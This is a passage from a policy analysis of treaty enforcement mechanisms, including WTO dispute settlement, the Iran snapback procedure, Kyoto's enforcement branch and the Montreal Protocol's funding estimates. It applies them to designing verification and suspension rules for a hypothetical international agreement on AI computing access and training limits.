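In practice, nobody can block these decisions, because doing so would require the vote of the government that won the case. The accused side can only delay the start of a case by one meeting. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American duties, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, an American objection will have no effect. In February, India had opposed a second request from China, and the members set up the panel anyway.

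In return for this automatic help, members give up the right to judge for themselves whether another member has broken the rules. Article 23 of the Understanding forbids them to make that determination alone or to retaliate before the Dispute Settlement Body authorises it. The ban is not enforced automatically, however, and the United States imposed the duties on Brazil after its own investigations under American law. Brazil argues that the duties breach the Understanding as well as the GATT.

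The winner of a case chooses which concessions to suspend, starting if possible in the same sector of trade as the violation, but the amount must equal the harm it suffered. If the loser disputes the amount, the original panel or an arbitrator sets it, and both sides must accept the result. The winner cannot retaliate during the arbitration, and it must stop retaliating once the loser removes the offending measure or otherwise repairs the harm.

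Arbitrators can compare lost exports with new tariffs because both are sums of money. An AI agreement could similarly measure computing access and training limits in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), but equal amounts would not have equal effects. A restrained party that had missed a million chip-hours of access might then train a model with a million more than its limit allowed. Hospitals and universities could have used the missing hours without endangering anyone, while the same number of hours in a single training run might produce the kind of model the limits exist to prevent.

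The procedure can still work against a major power. Around the end of 2025, the members authorised the European Union to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, in line with an arbitrator's decision. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO notice reprinted by a Shanghai university, records the authorisation. The United States had not appealed the rulings against it, but the process still took almost seven years from the European Union's complaint in January 2019.

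The Understanding's own timetable is shorter but still slow. The two sides first talk for 60 days. A panel and an appeal then take about a year, the loser may get up to 15 months to comply, and arbitration over the amount of retaliation can add another two months. If every step took the time allowed, a state would wait more than two and a half years before it could retaliate, and in that time a frontier state could build several data centres one after another.

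### The vote that nobody reversed

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, should have seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each case. The Understanding has no special rule for appointing them, so the Dispute Settlement Body does it by ordinary consensus, and a single objection can block an appointment.

The United States began to block new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body in 2017. The body shrank as its members' terms ended, and in December 2019 it no longer had the three people it needed to hear a new case. A year later it had no members left, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry (*Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*). The European Union maintains that WTO members have had no guaranteed access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019 (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting* (2026)).

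Panels still issue rulings, but a losing state can file an appeal that nobody can hear. The members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is complete, so the ruling never takes effect. This gives the loser back the veto that reversed consensus had taken away. Saudi Arabia did this in its dispute with Qatar, and the United States did it to defend its metal tariffs.

The United States used both vetoes at a meeting on 24 February 2026. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. It also appealed to that empty body against a ruling it had lost to China over clean energy tax credits. Naidu (2026) argues in *Into the Void* that governments demanding stricter subsidy rules for others have shown that they can break the existing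 ones "without meaningful consequence". By 24 November, the proposal had 132 sponsors and had failed 102 times.

Members other than the United States have also appealed in this way. In November 2025 the European Union and Indonesia each appealed parts of a panel's ruling on steel duties, though the European Union said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join a substitute scheme in which members agree to send appeals to arbitrators. The scheme is voluntary, so it can't bind a state that would rather have no appeal at all.

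The American government has a substantive complaint. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the United States Trade Representative argued that WTO dispute settlement had departed from the text that members agreed to. It did not want the United States to become subject to rules that Congress had not approved. In November, the government said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the Appellate Body going beyond the agreements. Most members do not think this justifies closing the Appellate Body, but reversed consensus makes mistakes harder to correct, and a government that can't stop a bad ruling has a reason to act against the people who make the rulings.

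The Understanding has a better rule for appointing panels. If the two sides can't agree on the panelists within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them, so no government can stop a panel from forming by rejecting every candidate. A similar fallback for the Appellate Body, or a rule that its members stay in office until replaced, would have made the American objections much less effective.

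An AI agreement would need the same protection at every step on which a finding depends. If one frontier state could stop the others from approving the budget, appointing the decision-makers or calling the meeting, it could prevent a finding without winning the vote on its own conduct. Negotiators could also let a finding take effect while an appeal is pending. A state could then no longer delay a finding by appealing to a court with no judges, but a state with a good defence would have to bear the suspension until its appeal was heard.

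### Sanctions that returned by default

In the Iran nuclear deal, governments used a reversed rule that took only 30 days. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 of 2015 and lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them. Resolution 2231 instead lets a participant in the deal notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then return after 30 days unless the Council votes to continue the relief, a process diplomats call "snapback".

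France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September that, according to Russia, covered all its nuclear facilities, but the European governments did not think this was enough.

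South Korea, the Council's president, put forward a draft to continue the relief, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. The draft needed nine votes and received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members voted against it, including Britain, France and the United States, while Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the arrangement for six months to allow more talks. That draft failed by the same vote, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

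Even if the first draft had won nine votes, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed it. A permanent member's veto normally protects an accused state that it supports. In this case, the sanctions would take effect unless the Council adopted a resolution to stop them, so a veto would have let the accusation stand.

Russia and China objected to the procedure. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that Russia argued there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for invoking it. Russia also called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal and the resolution. China blamed the American withdrawal of 2018, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its own compliance. Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification by a participant that believed there was significant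 non-performance.

As Britain read the rule, nobody had to decide whether the Europeans had kept their own promises or whether the American withdrawal excused Iran. France could at least cite IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. The rule is weak because the outcome did not depend on this evidence. Even if Britain had invented its complaint, it could have vetoed any Council resolution to continue the sanctions relief.

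Governments disputed the result, although the rule suggests it is automatic. After the second vote, Russia's representative said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran called the procedure void, while Britain insisted that every UN member had to apply the sanctions. As with the Indus Waters Treaty, governments acted on opposite views of what was in force.

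An earlier attempt, in August 2020, had failed for a related reason. The United States invoked the same procedure two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members opposed it, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone ignored the announcement. A treaty with a reversed rule therefore has to settle beforehand who may start the process, because a dispute over that can prevent the default from taking effect.

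The deal also gave its two sides unequal remedies. The Western powers could bring back global sanctions by default. Iran could stop observing its own limits, as it did from 2019, but it had no procedure for restoring American sanctions relief automatically unless a vote blocked it. A reversed voting rule favours whichever side may trigger it, which is not necessarily the restrained party.

### Three claims under six voting rules

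To compare these rules, suppose that in the 60-party example a restrained party accuses a frontier state of failing to deliver and asks to suspend its own training limits. No panel or expert examines the claim before the vote. Every party votes, and the five frontier states and their 15 dependents all oppose the claim.

The first claim is genuine, and the other 40 parties support it. The second is a pretext, and only ten of them support it. The third is doubtful, perhaps because the two sides count the delivered hours differently, and it has 25 supporters and 35 opponents.

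| Rule | Votes that decide the claim | Genuine (40–20) | Doubtful (25–35) | Pretextual (10–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | One objection defeats it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds | It needs 40 votes in favour | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Double majority | It needs 3 of 5 frontier states and 28 of 55 restrained parties | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reversed consensus | Only 60 votes against can stop it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
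| Reversal by two-thirds | 40 votes against stop it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Reversal by simple majority | 31 votes against stop it | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Consensus and the double majority both block the genuine claim. Under the double majority, three frontier states voting no would defeat the claim even if all 55 restrained parties supported it. Excluding the accused state from the vote would help little, because the claim would still need support from most of the other four. Montreal's version of this rule is less severe because dozens of developed countries are harder to keep united than five states.

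Reversed consensus fails in the opposite way. The complaining state will always support its own claim, so the other parties cannot block it even when it is a pretext. The rule is tolerable at the WTO because a panel hears both sides before the members vote on a report. In an AI agreement without that earlier check, reversed consensus would in effect let each state judge for itself.

The other three rules give the right result for both the genuine and the pretextual claim, but some of those results would change if only a few governments switched their votes. Governments do switch under pressure, so it matters how many would have to do so to produce the wrong result.

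| Rule | Switches needed to defeat the genuine claim | Switches needed to save the pretextual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1 | 30 |
| Reversal by simple majority | 11 | 20 |
| Reversal by two-thirds | 20 | 11 |

Under the ordinary two-thirds rule, a frontier state could defeat the genuine claim by winning over one of the 40 governments, perhaps by offering it extra computing access. Under reversal by simple majority, it would have to win over 11. That rule would also hinder a state with a false claim, which would have to win over 20 opponents. Reversal by two-thirds protects the genuine claim better, but the state with the false claim would need only 11 more supporters.

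Requiring a two-thirds vote to reverse a claim creates a further problem if frontier states can make claims too. A frontier state could falsely accuse a restrained party of exceeding its limits in order to cut off its access. The claim would stand with 21 supporters, because only 39 parties could oppose it, one short of two-thirds. The five frontier states and their 15 dependents number 20, so they would need one more supporter. A claim would need 30 supporters to survive reversal by simple majority, so the same group would need ten more.

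When everyone votes, reversal by simple majority works almost like an ordinary majority rule, except that a tie favours the claim. The two rules differ more when states abstain or stay away. If it takes 31 votes to stop a claim however many parties attend, every absence helps the complaining state. If 20 of the pretextual claim's 50 opponents abstained to avoid a quarrel with the state that made it, only 30 would vote against it and the false claim would stand. Abstentions had a similar effect in the Security Council in September 2025, when relief for Iran needed nine votes in favour and abstentions did not count towards them.

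Negotiators could instead count only the votes cast. The pretextual claim would then lose by 30 to 10 despite the 20 abstentions. The genuine claim would remain well protected, because its 20 opponents would win only if at least 21 of its 40 supporters abstained. But if the parties failed to meet, as they might if one government could block the meeting, there would be no vote and either claim would stand.

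The parties must also be able to vote before the suspension begins, or a state with a false claim could finish a large training run before its 50 opponents met. The Iran procedure delayed the sanctions for 30 days and held the vote within that period. An AI agreement could likewise require a short wait and an emergency meeting, and the suspension would take effect unless the meeting stopped it.

The doubtful claim is the hardest to judge from the vote count. Thirty-five parties oppose it, but 20 of them are the frontier states and their dependents. The other 40 parties support it by 25 to 15. If a simple majority can reverse a finding, the outcome therefore depends on states that may be voting to protect a patron. Excluding the five frontier states would leave 30 against and 25 in favour, so the claim would still fail. Excluding the 15 dependents as well would let the claim stand, but no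 government would agree to a treaty that listed it as another country's dependent.

The 25 supporters may also be wrong. Some may vote yes only because they resent the frontier state or hope to suspend their own limits next. A government that can't check the delivery figures may vote with its allies.

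## Can independent experts make the finding?

In the 60-party example, some governments would vote on the missing computing hours without being able to check the figures. Independent experts could examine the evidence before the vote, or make the decision themselves. Governments have used experts in both ways. At the WTO, experts can advise on whether a developing country is ready to carry out a commitment. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts estimate how much money developing countries need, and governments then negotiate the amount. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a body of ten people could suspend a state's right to trade emissions without asking the other parties.

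### A country that isn't ready

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, requires members to simplify their customs procedures, for example by letting traders file all their documents in one place. Each developing country decides which of three categories each measure belongs in. It applies Category A measures at once, Category B measures after a delay, and Category C measures after a delay and once it has received the outside help it needs.

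Under Article 13, reproduced in the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, a developing country need not carry out a measure while it lacks the capacity to do so. This wording is clearer than the Montreal Protocol's "depend upon".

Article 17 deals with ordinary delays. A developing country that expects to miss a date must notify the Committee on Trade Facilitation at least 120 days beforehand, giving its reasons and a new date. Late or insufficient assistance is an accepted reason. An extension of up to 18 months is automatic. Least developed countries need to give only 90 days' notice and automatically get up to three years. A longer or second extension requires the consensus of the committee, which is open to every member.

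Article 18 applies to a country that has failed to get an extension, or that unforeseen circumstances prevented from getting one. The country assesses its own capacity and notifies the committee if it still can't apply a Category C measure.

| Time | Step | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The country sends its notice, and nobody may bring a WTO dispute against it on the issue | It needs no approval |
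| By day 60 | The committee sets up a group of five independent experts | After 20 days, the WTO's Director-General chooses them |
| About day 200 | The experts make a recommendation, within 120 days of the group's composition | The text gives no voting rule for the group |
| Next committee meeting | The committee considers the recommendation | A developing country's protection ends anyway |
| Up to 24 months after that meeting | The committee may still decide a least developed country's case | That country's protection ends anyway |

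The committee planned to meet in February, June and October 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Begin Preparations for 2026 Trade Facilitation Review* (2025). A developing country could therefore expect roughly seven to eleven months of protection.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, these rules specify when the protection ends if the parties deadlock. They also give rich members no reason to delay the experts, because the protection lasts until the committee has met after receiving the experts' recommendation. But once the experts have reported, a member that wants to sue a developing country can let the committee's meeting pass without a decision and then file its case.

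The committee must consider the recommendation but doesn't have to follow it. A country that loses its protection could still argue before a dispute panel that Article 13 excuses it, and use the experts' report as evidence. The agreement doesn't require the panel to accept the report.

The experts also assess only whether the country lacks capacity, not whether a donor broke a promise. Under Article 21, donors agree to help on "mutually agreed terms", with no stated amount, so there may be no exact promise to break. Rich members could accept such a procedure because the experts never judge their conduct. It would be of little use to a restrained party in an AI agreement, because that party would need a finding about what the frontier state delivered.

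### Extensions, but no expert group

No country is known to have used Article 18. The WTO's first review of the agreement, completed in 2021, reports notices under Articles 15, 16 and 17 but none under Article 18. It also reports that members used the simpler procedure to send 23 requests for more time between 2019 and 2021. Thirteen sought extensions short enough to be automatic, and the committee approved all four of the longer ones that arrived on time. The other six arrived late, and the committee could not reach consensus to approve any of them.

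A country that misses the notice deadline could lose its right to an expert group as well as the extension. Article 18 is open to a member that has "fulfilled the procedures" of Article 17, and other members could argue that a late country has not done so.

Requests have since become much more common. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* reports a total of 364 by the February 2026 meeting, three-quarters of them for Category C measures. The 2021 review counted 71 when it treated each measure separately, and the newer figure was presumably counted the same way.

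Nobody has needed the experts, probably because extensions are easy to get. Least developed countries need the experts even less, because the agreement shields these countries from disputes for eight years after they implement a Category B or C measure. But about a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). EconoTimes' *WTO Members Renew Year-End Goal for Trade Facilitation Review* (2026) reports that developing countries worry about the future of the WTO's assistance facility because donor funding is uncertain. If the money runs out as these deadlines arrive, some country may send the first notice.

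The agreement did less well at getting information from donors. Article 16 requires them to report what assistance they have arranged and how it is progressing. By October 2021 recipients had filed 17 notifications on these subjects, and donors had filed none. An expert group investigating why help had not arrived would have had to rely mainly on the recipient's account.

### Kyoto's enforcement branch

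The Kyoto Protocol gave experts more power. It set emission limits for developed countries, which could trade emission units with one another to meet them. A compliance committee began work in 2006, and its enforcement branch decided whether these countries had met their limits, reported their emissions properly and remained eligible to trade.

The parties elected the branch's ten members, but the members served as individuals and had to have legal experience. One came from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, two more from developed countries and two more from developing countries. In practice this meant about four members from developed countries and six from developing ones.

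The members first sought consensus. If that failed, a decision needed three-quarters of those voting, including a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of those from developing countries. With all ten voting, any three could block a decision. If four of the ten were from developed countries, any two of those four could also block it, because the other two would not be a majority of that group.

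This is a double majority like the Montreal Protocol's, though under the formal rules it is easier to block. The branch nevertheless ruled against several states. Its members did not take voting instructions from their governments, and a typical case concerned one country's accounts, so the other developed countries had little reason to unite in its defence.

It also helped that no government had to make the accusation. Expert review teams checked each developed country's emissions figures every year and referred unresolved problems to the committee. If a country's figures were missing or unreliable, the team could replace them with a cautious estimate, so that the country gained nothing by leaving gaps. In 2006, by contrast, South Africa complained on behalf of the developing countries that 15 developed countries had not filed progress reports. The complaint went to the committee's other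 branch, an advisory one, which could not get enough votes to decide most of the cases either way.

By the end of 2012 the enforcement branch had taken up cases involving eight countries. It suspended the trading rights of Greece in 2008, Croatia in 2009, Bulgaria in 2010, and Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in 2011. The cases were mostly about faulty emissions accounts. Greece repaired its reporting system and regained its rights within seven months. The other five had regained theirs by the end of 2012.

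Croatia had appealed to the full meeting of the parties, which could override the branch on a question of due process, but only by a three-quarters vote. Croatia withdrew the appeal in 2011, before the parties had decided it. The branch's decision stayed in force while the appeal was pending, so Croatia gained nothing from the delay, unlike a WTO member that appeals to the empty Appellate Body.

A state could avoid a ruling by withdrawing from the protocol, as Canada did. It had promised to cut its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose far above it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about $14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounts for the period were due, so the branch never ruled on the missed target. The main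 penalty would have been a deduction of 1.3 tonnes from Canada's allowance for the next period for every excess tonne, but Canada did not intend to accept limits for that period anyway.

The branch's power therefore depended on states wanting to stay in the system. Greece and Bulgaria wanted their trading rights back and could get them by fixing their accounts, but Canada could avoid a large bill by leaving. The branch also had no power to rule on whether developed countries had given poorer ones the money they promised in another article of the protocol.

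### Pricing the needs of the Multilateral Fund

Experts can estimate how much better-placed states ought to provide. Every three years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol ask its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel how much money the Multilateral Fund needs. The panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) covers 2027–2029. Nineteen experts worked on it, 12 from developing countries and seven from developed ones. The parties had told the panel to use a method "informed by, but independent of" the Fund's business plan.

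The experts started with the limits that developing countries must meet. These countries must cut HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer, by 97.5% by 2030. They must also begin to limit HFCs, a later substitute that does not damage the ozone layer but warms the climate. The experts calculated how much of each chemical the countries had to give up, then multiplied the amounts by the typical cost of replacing them in each industry. They deducted 15% in manufacturing because the Fund does not pay for foreign-owned factories.

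In a hypothetical case, a country has to replace 100 tonnes in its refrigerator factories at $10 a kilogram. That would cost $1 million, and the Fund would need $850,000 after the deduction. The experts added money for plans the Fund had already approved, for verification and energy efficiency, and for running costs.

| Item | Low estimate ($ million) | High estimate ($ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
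| Ending HCFC use | 451 | 573 | 122 |
| Reducing HFC use | 702 | 1,053 | 351 |
| National ozone offices and administration | 129 | 129 | 0 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 | 473 |

More than half of the difference between the totals comes from the timing of the spending, not the cost of the work. The experts offered two ways of spreading the HFC spending over the nine years to 2035, and the choice between them accounts for $268 million. The option that costs less in 2027–2029 leaves more of the spending for later years.

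Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that governments questioned the panel's assumptions at a meeting in Bangkok. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to start from the amounts countries actually use, which can be well below what they are allowed. Japan doubted that all 19 developing countries still outside the HFC rules would join by 2029, and the panel conceded that this was optimistic. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the Fund to receive what the panel said it needed. Several developing countries complained that items were missing, such as digital tools for technicians.

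The parties sent the panel a list of revisions, including greater use of cost data from the previous six years. By November the range had fallen slightly, to between $1,230 million and $1,692 million, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The estimate had no legal effect unless the parties gave it one. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026), issued in August, left the size of the budget blank. On 7 November, the parties meeting in Kigali settled on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of what the panel had recommended. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $335 million of this is carried over from earlier years and $360 million is new. For 2024–2026, the parties had approved $525.6 million in new contributions.

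The Ozone Secretariat calls the result "adequate", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs. The large sum left over supports the donors' argument that earlier estimates were too high, although slow project approval could also leave money unspent.

A developing country that later missed its HFC limits could use the panel's figures in a notice under Article 5(6). Donors would answer that they had paid the full amount that all parties, including developing countries, had agreed to. Because the panel estimated a future need, its figures could show a broken promise only if the promise was to meet that need. An AI agreement that promised "adequate" computing access would lead to the same argument about assumptions, whereas experts could more easily judge whether a party had provided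 a stated number of hours.

### What experts need

An expert finding depends on a measurable obligation, access to data held by the accused state, appointments that neither side can stall, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if governments ignore the report. None of these treaties provides all five for promised aid.

| Condition | Trade Facilitation Agreement | Kyoto enforcement branch | Montreal Protocol panel |
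|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable obligation | No fixed amount of assistance | Tonnes of emissions | A need that depends on assumptions |
| Data | Donors filed no reports by late 2021 | Annual reports, with cautious estimates to fill gaps | National reports and the Fund's cost records |
| Appointments | The Director-General breaks a deadlock | The parties elect the members | The panel forms its own task force |
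| Deadline | 120 days for the experts | About eight months for an ordinary case | In time for the parties' meeting |
| If governments ignore the report | The country's protection runs out | The decision stands | The parties choose their own figure |

A measurable obligation to provide computing access is fairly easy to write. Negotiators could specify the amount of computation, or the number of hours on a particular chip. Hours alone are not enough, because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one. WTO arbitrators already do something harder when they put a value on lost trade.

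Access to AI models is harder to define. A frontier state could answer every query it had promised to and still supply an outdated model or a slow service. Negotiators could entitle recipients to the same models, at the same speed, as the frontier state's own paying customers receive, so that experts could compare the two services.

Appointments would be harder to keep neutral than at the WTO. A treaty could easily copy the WTO's fallback of letting the Director-General choose panelists, but many of the people who can interpret data-centre records work, or recently worked, for companies in the frontier states. Governments accept the mixed membership of the Montreal panel partly because it only gives advice. If an AI panel's findings allowed restrained parties to lift their limits, governments would fight much harder over who sat on it.

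The WTO's 200 days would also be too slow for a dispute about AI training. A permanent panel could shorten the wait by recording deliveries every month, as Kyoto's review teams checked emissions every year. It would already have most of the figures when a complaint arrived, and might need only a few weeks to hear the frontier state's explanation.

Getting data held by the accused state would probably be the hardest condition to meet, especially for models. Experts could confirm the recipients' count of computing hours by running unannounced standard test jobs through the recipients' accounts and timing the results. This would establish the 40% figure without anyone entering a data centre. The experts would still need the frontier state's own records to check whether a chip shortage had caused the shortfall.

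Kyoto's treatment of missing data could help. If the frontier state refused to open its records, the panel could reject its excuse and count the hours as undelivered. The state would then no longer benefit from secrecy, but a state with an honest explanation and a real security concern would have to choose between proving its explanation and keeping its records secret.

That rule works less well if the promise is access to a state's most capable models. Tests can show that a model is weaker than a named model the state promised, but not that the state has a better one in reserve. To establish that, experts would have to know what the state's companies and armed forces had built, which is the information those organizations guard most closely. Nor is there an obvious cautious estimate for a model that may not exist. A promise limited to models already on sale would avoid the problem, but it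 would let the frontier state keep its best models to itself.

A rule for what happens when a party ignores a report is easy to draft, but it is hard to get a leading AI power to accept one. If the report took effect automatically, restrained parties could lift their limits without any action by the frontier state, whereas a WTO ruling against a tariff depends on the losing government to remove the tariff. The frontier state could still respond by leaving, as Canada did, and withdraw the remaining 40% of the computing access.

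## How do wrongful suspensions trade off against blocked claims?

Stricter review prevents wrongful suspensions, which are those imposed when no failure occurred, whether the complaining state lied or misread the figures. It also tends to block more true claims, so the right amount of review depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### Counting both mistakes

Suppose restrained parties check their deliveries once a year, for a total of 2,000 checks. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates from any treaty's record. Advantaged parties really fail in 30% of the years, or 600. A restrained party that judges for itself suspends its limits in 90% of those years, because it sometimes misses a failure or chooses not to act. It also suspends in 40% of the other 1,400 years. That makes 540 justified suspensions and 560 wrongful ones, so about 51% of its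 suspensions are wrongful.

If a panel must approve each suspension before it starts, and it upholds 85% of true claims and 10% of false ones, there are 459 justified suspensions and 56 wrongful ones. The wrongful share of suspensions falls to about 11%, but 141 real failures, or about 24%, go without a remedy. The panel rejected a true claim in 81 of these years, and nobody made a claim in the other 60.

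The comparison is with a body in which the advantaged parties can usually block a finding, as they could under the double majority in the earlier vote count. We assume that this body recognises 20% of real failures and never approves a false claim.

| Procedure | Justified suspensions | Real failures without a remedy | Wrongful suspensions | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state judges for itself | 540 | 60 (10%) | 560 | 51% |
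| A panel reviews each claim | 459 | 141 (24%) | 56 | 11% |
| Veto-prone body | 120 | 480 (80%) | 0 | 0% |

The veto-prone body makes no wrongful suspensions because it approves so few suspensions. To rank the three procedures, negotiators would have to decide how harmful a wrongful suspension is relative to an unremedied failure. If this ratio, r, is 2, a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm.

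Compared with self-judgement, the panel prevents 504 wrongful suspensions but leaves 81 more failures unremedied, so it does better if r is above 81/504, or about one-sixth. Compared with the veto-prone body, the panel remedies 339 more failures but allows 56 more wrongful suspensions, so it does better if r is below 339/56, or about six. The panel is the best of the three when r is between those values.

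In an AI agreement, r could be higher than six, because a wrongful suspension might let a state train a dangerous model. But most restrained parties have no data centre that could train one. Suppose one wrongful suspension in 20 led to a dangerous model and did 100 times as much harm as a year of missing computing hours, while the rest did no harm. Then r would average 5, and the panel would still be best. If one in ten led to a dangerous model, r would average 10, and the veto-prone body would be better.

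The example also treats the error rates as fixed, although states would change their behaviour to suit the rules. Economists' models of trade agreements and international organisations help show how.

### Putting a price on suspension

A state will make fewer false claims if suspension costs it something. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied escape clauses, which let a country temporarily set aside a trade commitment without breaking the agreement. In their model, two identical countries have promised each other low trade barriers. Each government then faces an unpredictable amount of pressure from its own industries. It can keep its promise, pay a cost *k* to use the escape clause for one period, or break the agreement, which ends cooperation for good.

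Let *B* be what the government would gain in that period by raising its barriers, and *K* the highest cost it would pay to stay in the agreement. As long as *k* is no higher than *K*, the government follows a simple rule:

keep the promise if *B* < *k*; pay and escape if *B* ≥ *k*

Suppose *K* is 10. If *k* is 4, a government that would gain 3 keeps its promise, while one that would gain 7 pays, escapes and returns in the next period. If *k* is 1, both escape, and the agreement achieves little. If *k* is 12, nobody uses the clause, and a government that would gain 15 leaves permanently. The countries do best with a moderate cost. Nobody has to measure the political pressure on a government, because its willingness to pay shows that the pressure is strong. The institution only has to confirm that the government has paid.

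Trade history fits the model. GATT's escape clause entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the less burdensome antidumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. An AI agreement could have the same problem if suspension carried heavy penalties but a security exception carried none, since states would use the exception instead.

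Rosendorff and Milner's model fits complaints about broken promises less well. Its governments accept a penalty in return for relief from their own domestic problems, whereas a restrained party would face the penalty because another party had failed to deliver. The penalty would therefore deter true claims as well as false ones. Suppose it cut suspensions from 90% to 70% of the years with a real failure, and from 40% to 10% of the years without one. Even without a panel, the share of suspensions that were wrongful would fall from 51% to 25%, but the share of real failures left without a remedy would rise from 10% to 30%.

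A deposit that the panel returned only when it upheld a claim would better separate true claims from false ones. At the panel's assumed error rates, a state would lose its deposit 15% of the time if its claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so the same deposit would cost a false claimant six times as much on average.

Rosendorff and Milner left bargaining between unequal countries for later work, but expected a country that absorbs shocks easily to prefer a higher cost. Frontier states would probably want suspension to be expensive too. A flat price would also deter the wrong states, because a poor country without data centres might not be able to afford it, while a country that expected to gain an advanced model would hardly notice it. The price would have to rise with the computing power a state could use while its limits were suspended.

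The same paper reports no clauses for temporary suspension in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles or most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons. It suggests that governments face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms control than over trade. Companies would probably lobby heavily against AI limits, which is a reason to include a suspension clause. But the trade model probably understates the harm from suspending AI limits, because a training run is hard to undo.

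### When each side has only its own evidence

A restrained party may honestly believe that it received too little, while the frontier state sees different figures and suspects a pretext. Park (2009) analysed a similar problem in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. In the model, two identical countries can secretly raise trade barriers, and each sees only unreliable private signs of what the other is doing. If the signs look bad enough, a country openly raises its tariff, and a tariff war of limited length follows.

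Both countries keep to the agreed level of protection in this model, so every tariff war begins with a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that a country raises one in a given period, the average value of the agreement to each country is:

value = payoff from cooperation − *p* × (payoff from striking first − payoff from being struck)

Suppose cooperation yields 10 per period, striking first yields 14, being struck yields 4 and a mutual tariff war yields 8. If *p* is 5%, the agreement is worth 9.5 per period. If *p* is 20%, it is worth 8, the same as a permanent tariff war. Countries therefore do better to tolerate a little hidden protection than to react to every faint sign of it. An AI agreement that allowed suspension over a 2% shortfall would have the same problem.

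Nobody can check whether a country that strikes first really saw bad signs. Since striking first is profitable for one period, it might do so without any evidence. Park shows that the war must be just long enough to cancel the profit:

length of the war × loss per period of war = gain from striking first

With *p* at 5%, the gain is 14 − 10 = 4 and the loss per period is 9.5 − 8 = 1.5, so the war must last about 2.7 periods (with later periods counting slightly less) for the loss to offset the gain. If the war were shorter, countries would start one on a pretext, and if it were longer, they would ignore good evidence to avoid starting one.

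A neutral third party removes this constraint. In Park's model, the WTO has no better evidence than the countries do, but it has no reason to lie about it. It can therefore let the injured country raise its tariff for a single period, with no tariff war afterwards. Countries could not use this mild punishment on their own, because each would profit from imposing it without evidence. The mild punishment is best when false alarms are rare. In Park's simulations, the third party helps a great deal when the evidence is fairly accurate and hardly at all when it is poor. That is a reason to measure computing hours more accurately before giving a panel more power.

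These results apply poorly to unequal states. Park notes that private punishment can fail if one country is much smaller than the other, or if the other side can retaliate almost at once. Both problems would arise in the 60-party example. A restrained party without data centres would never start a conflict that might lose it the access it still has, and a frontier state could also cut off that access within minutes. By contrast, the few restrained parties that could train a frontier model might gain so much from suspending first that only a very long conflict would deter a false claim. A panel would help with both groups, but the weaker states would still be unable to make a credible threat of conflict.

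### When the promise is unclear

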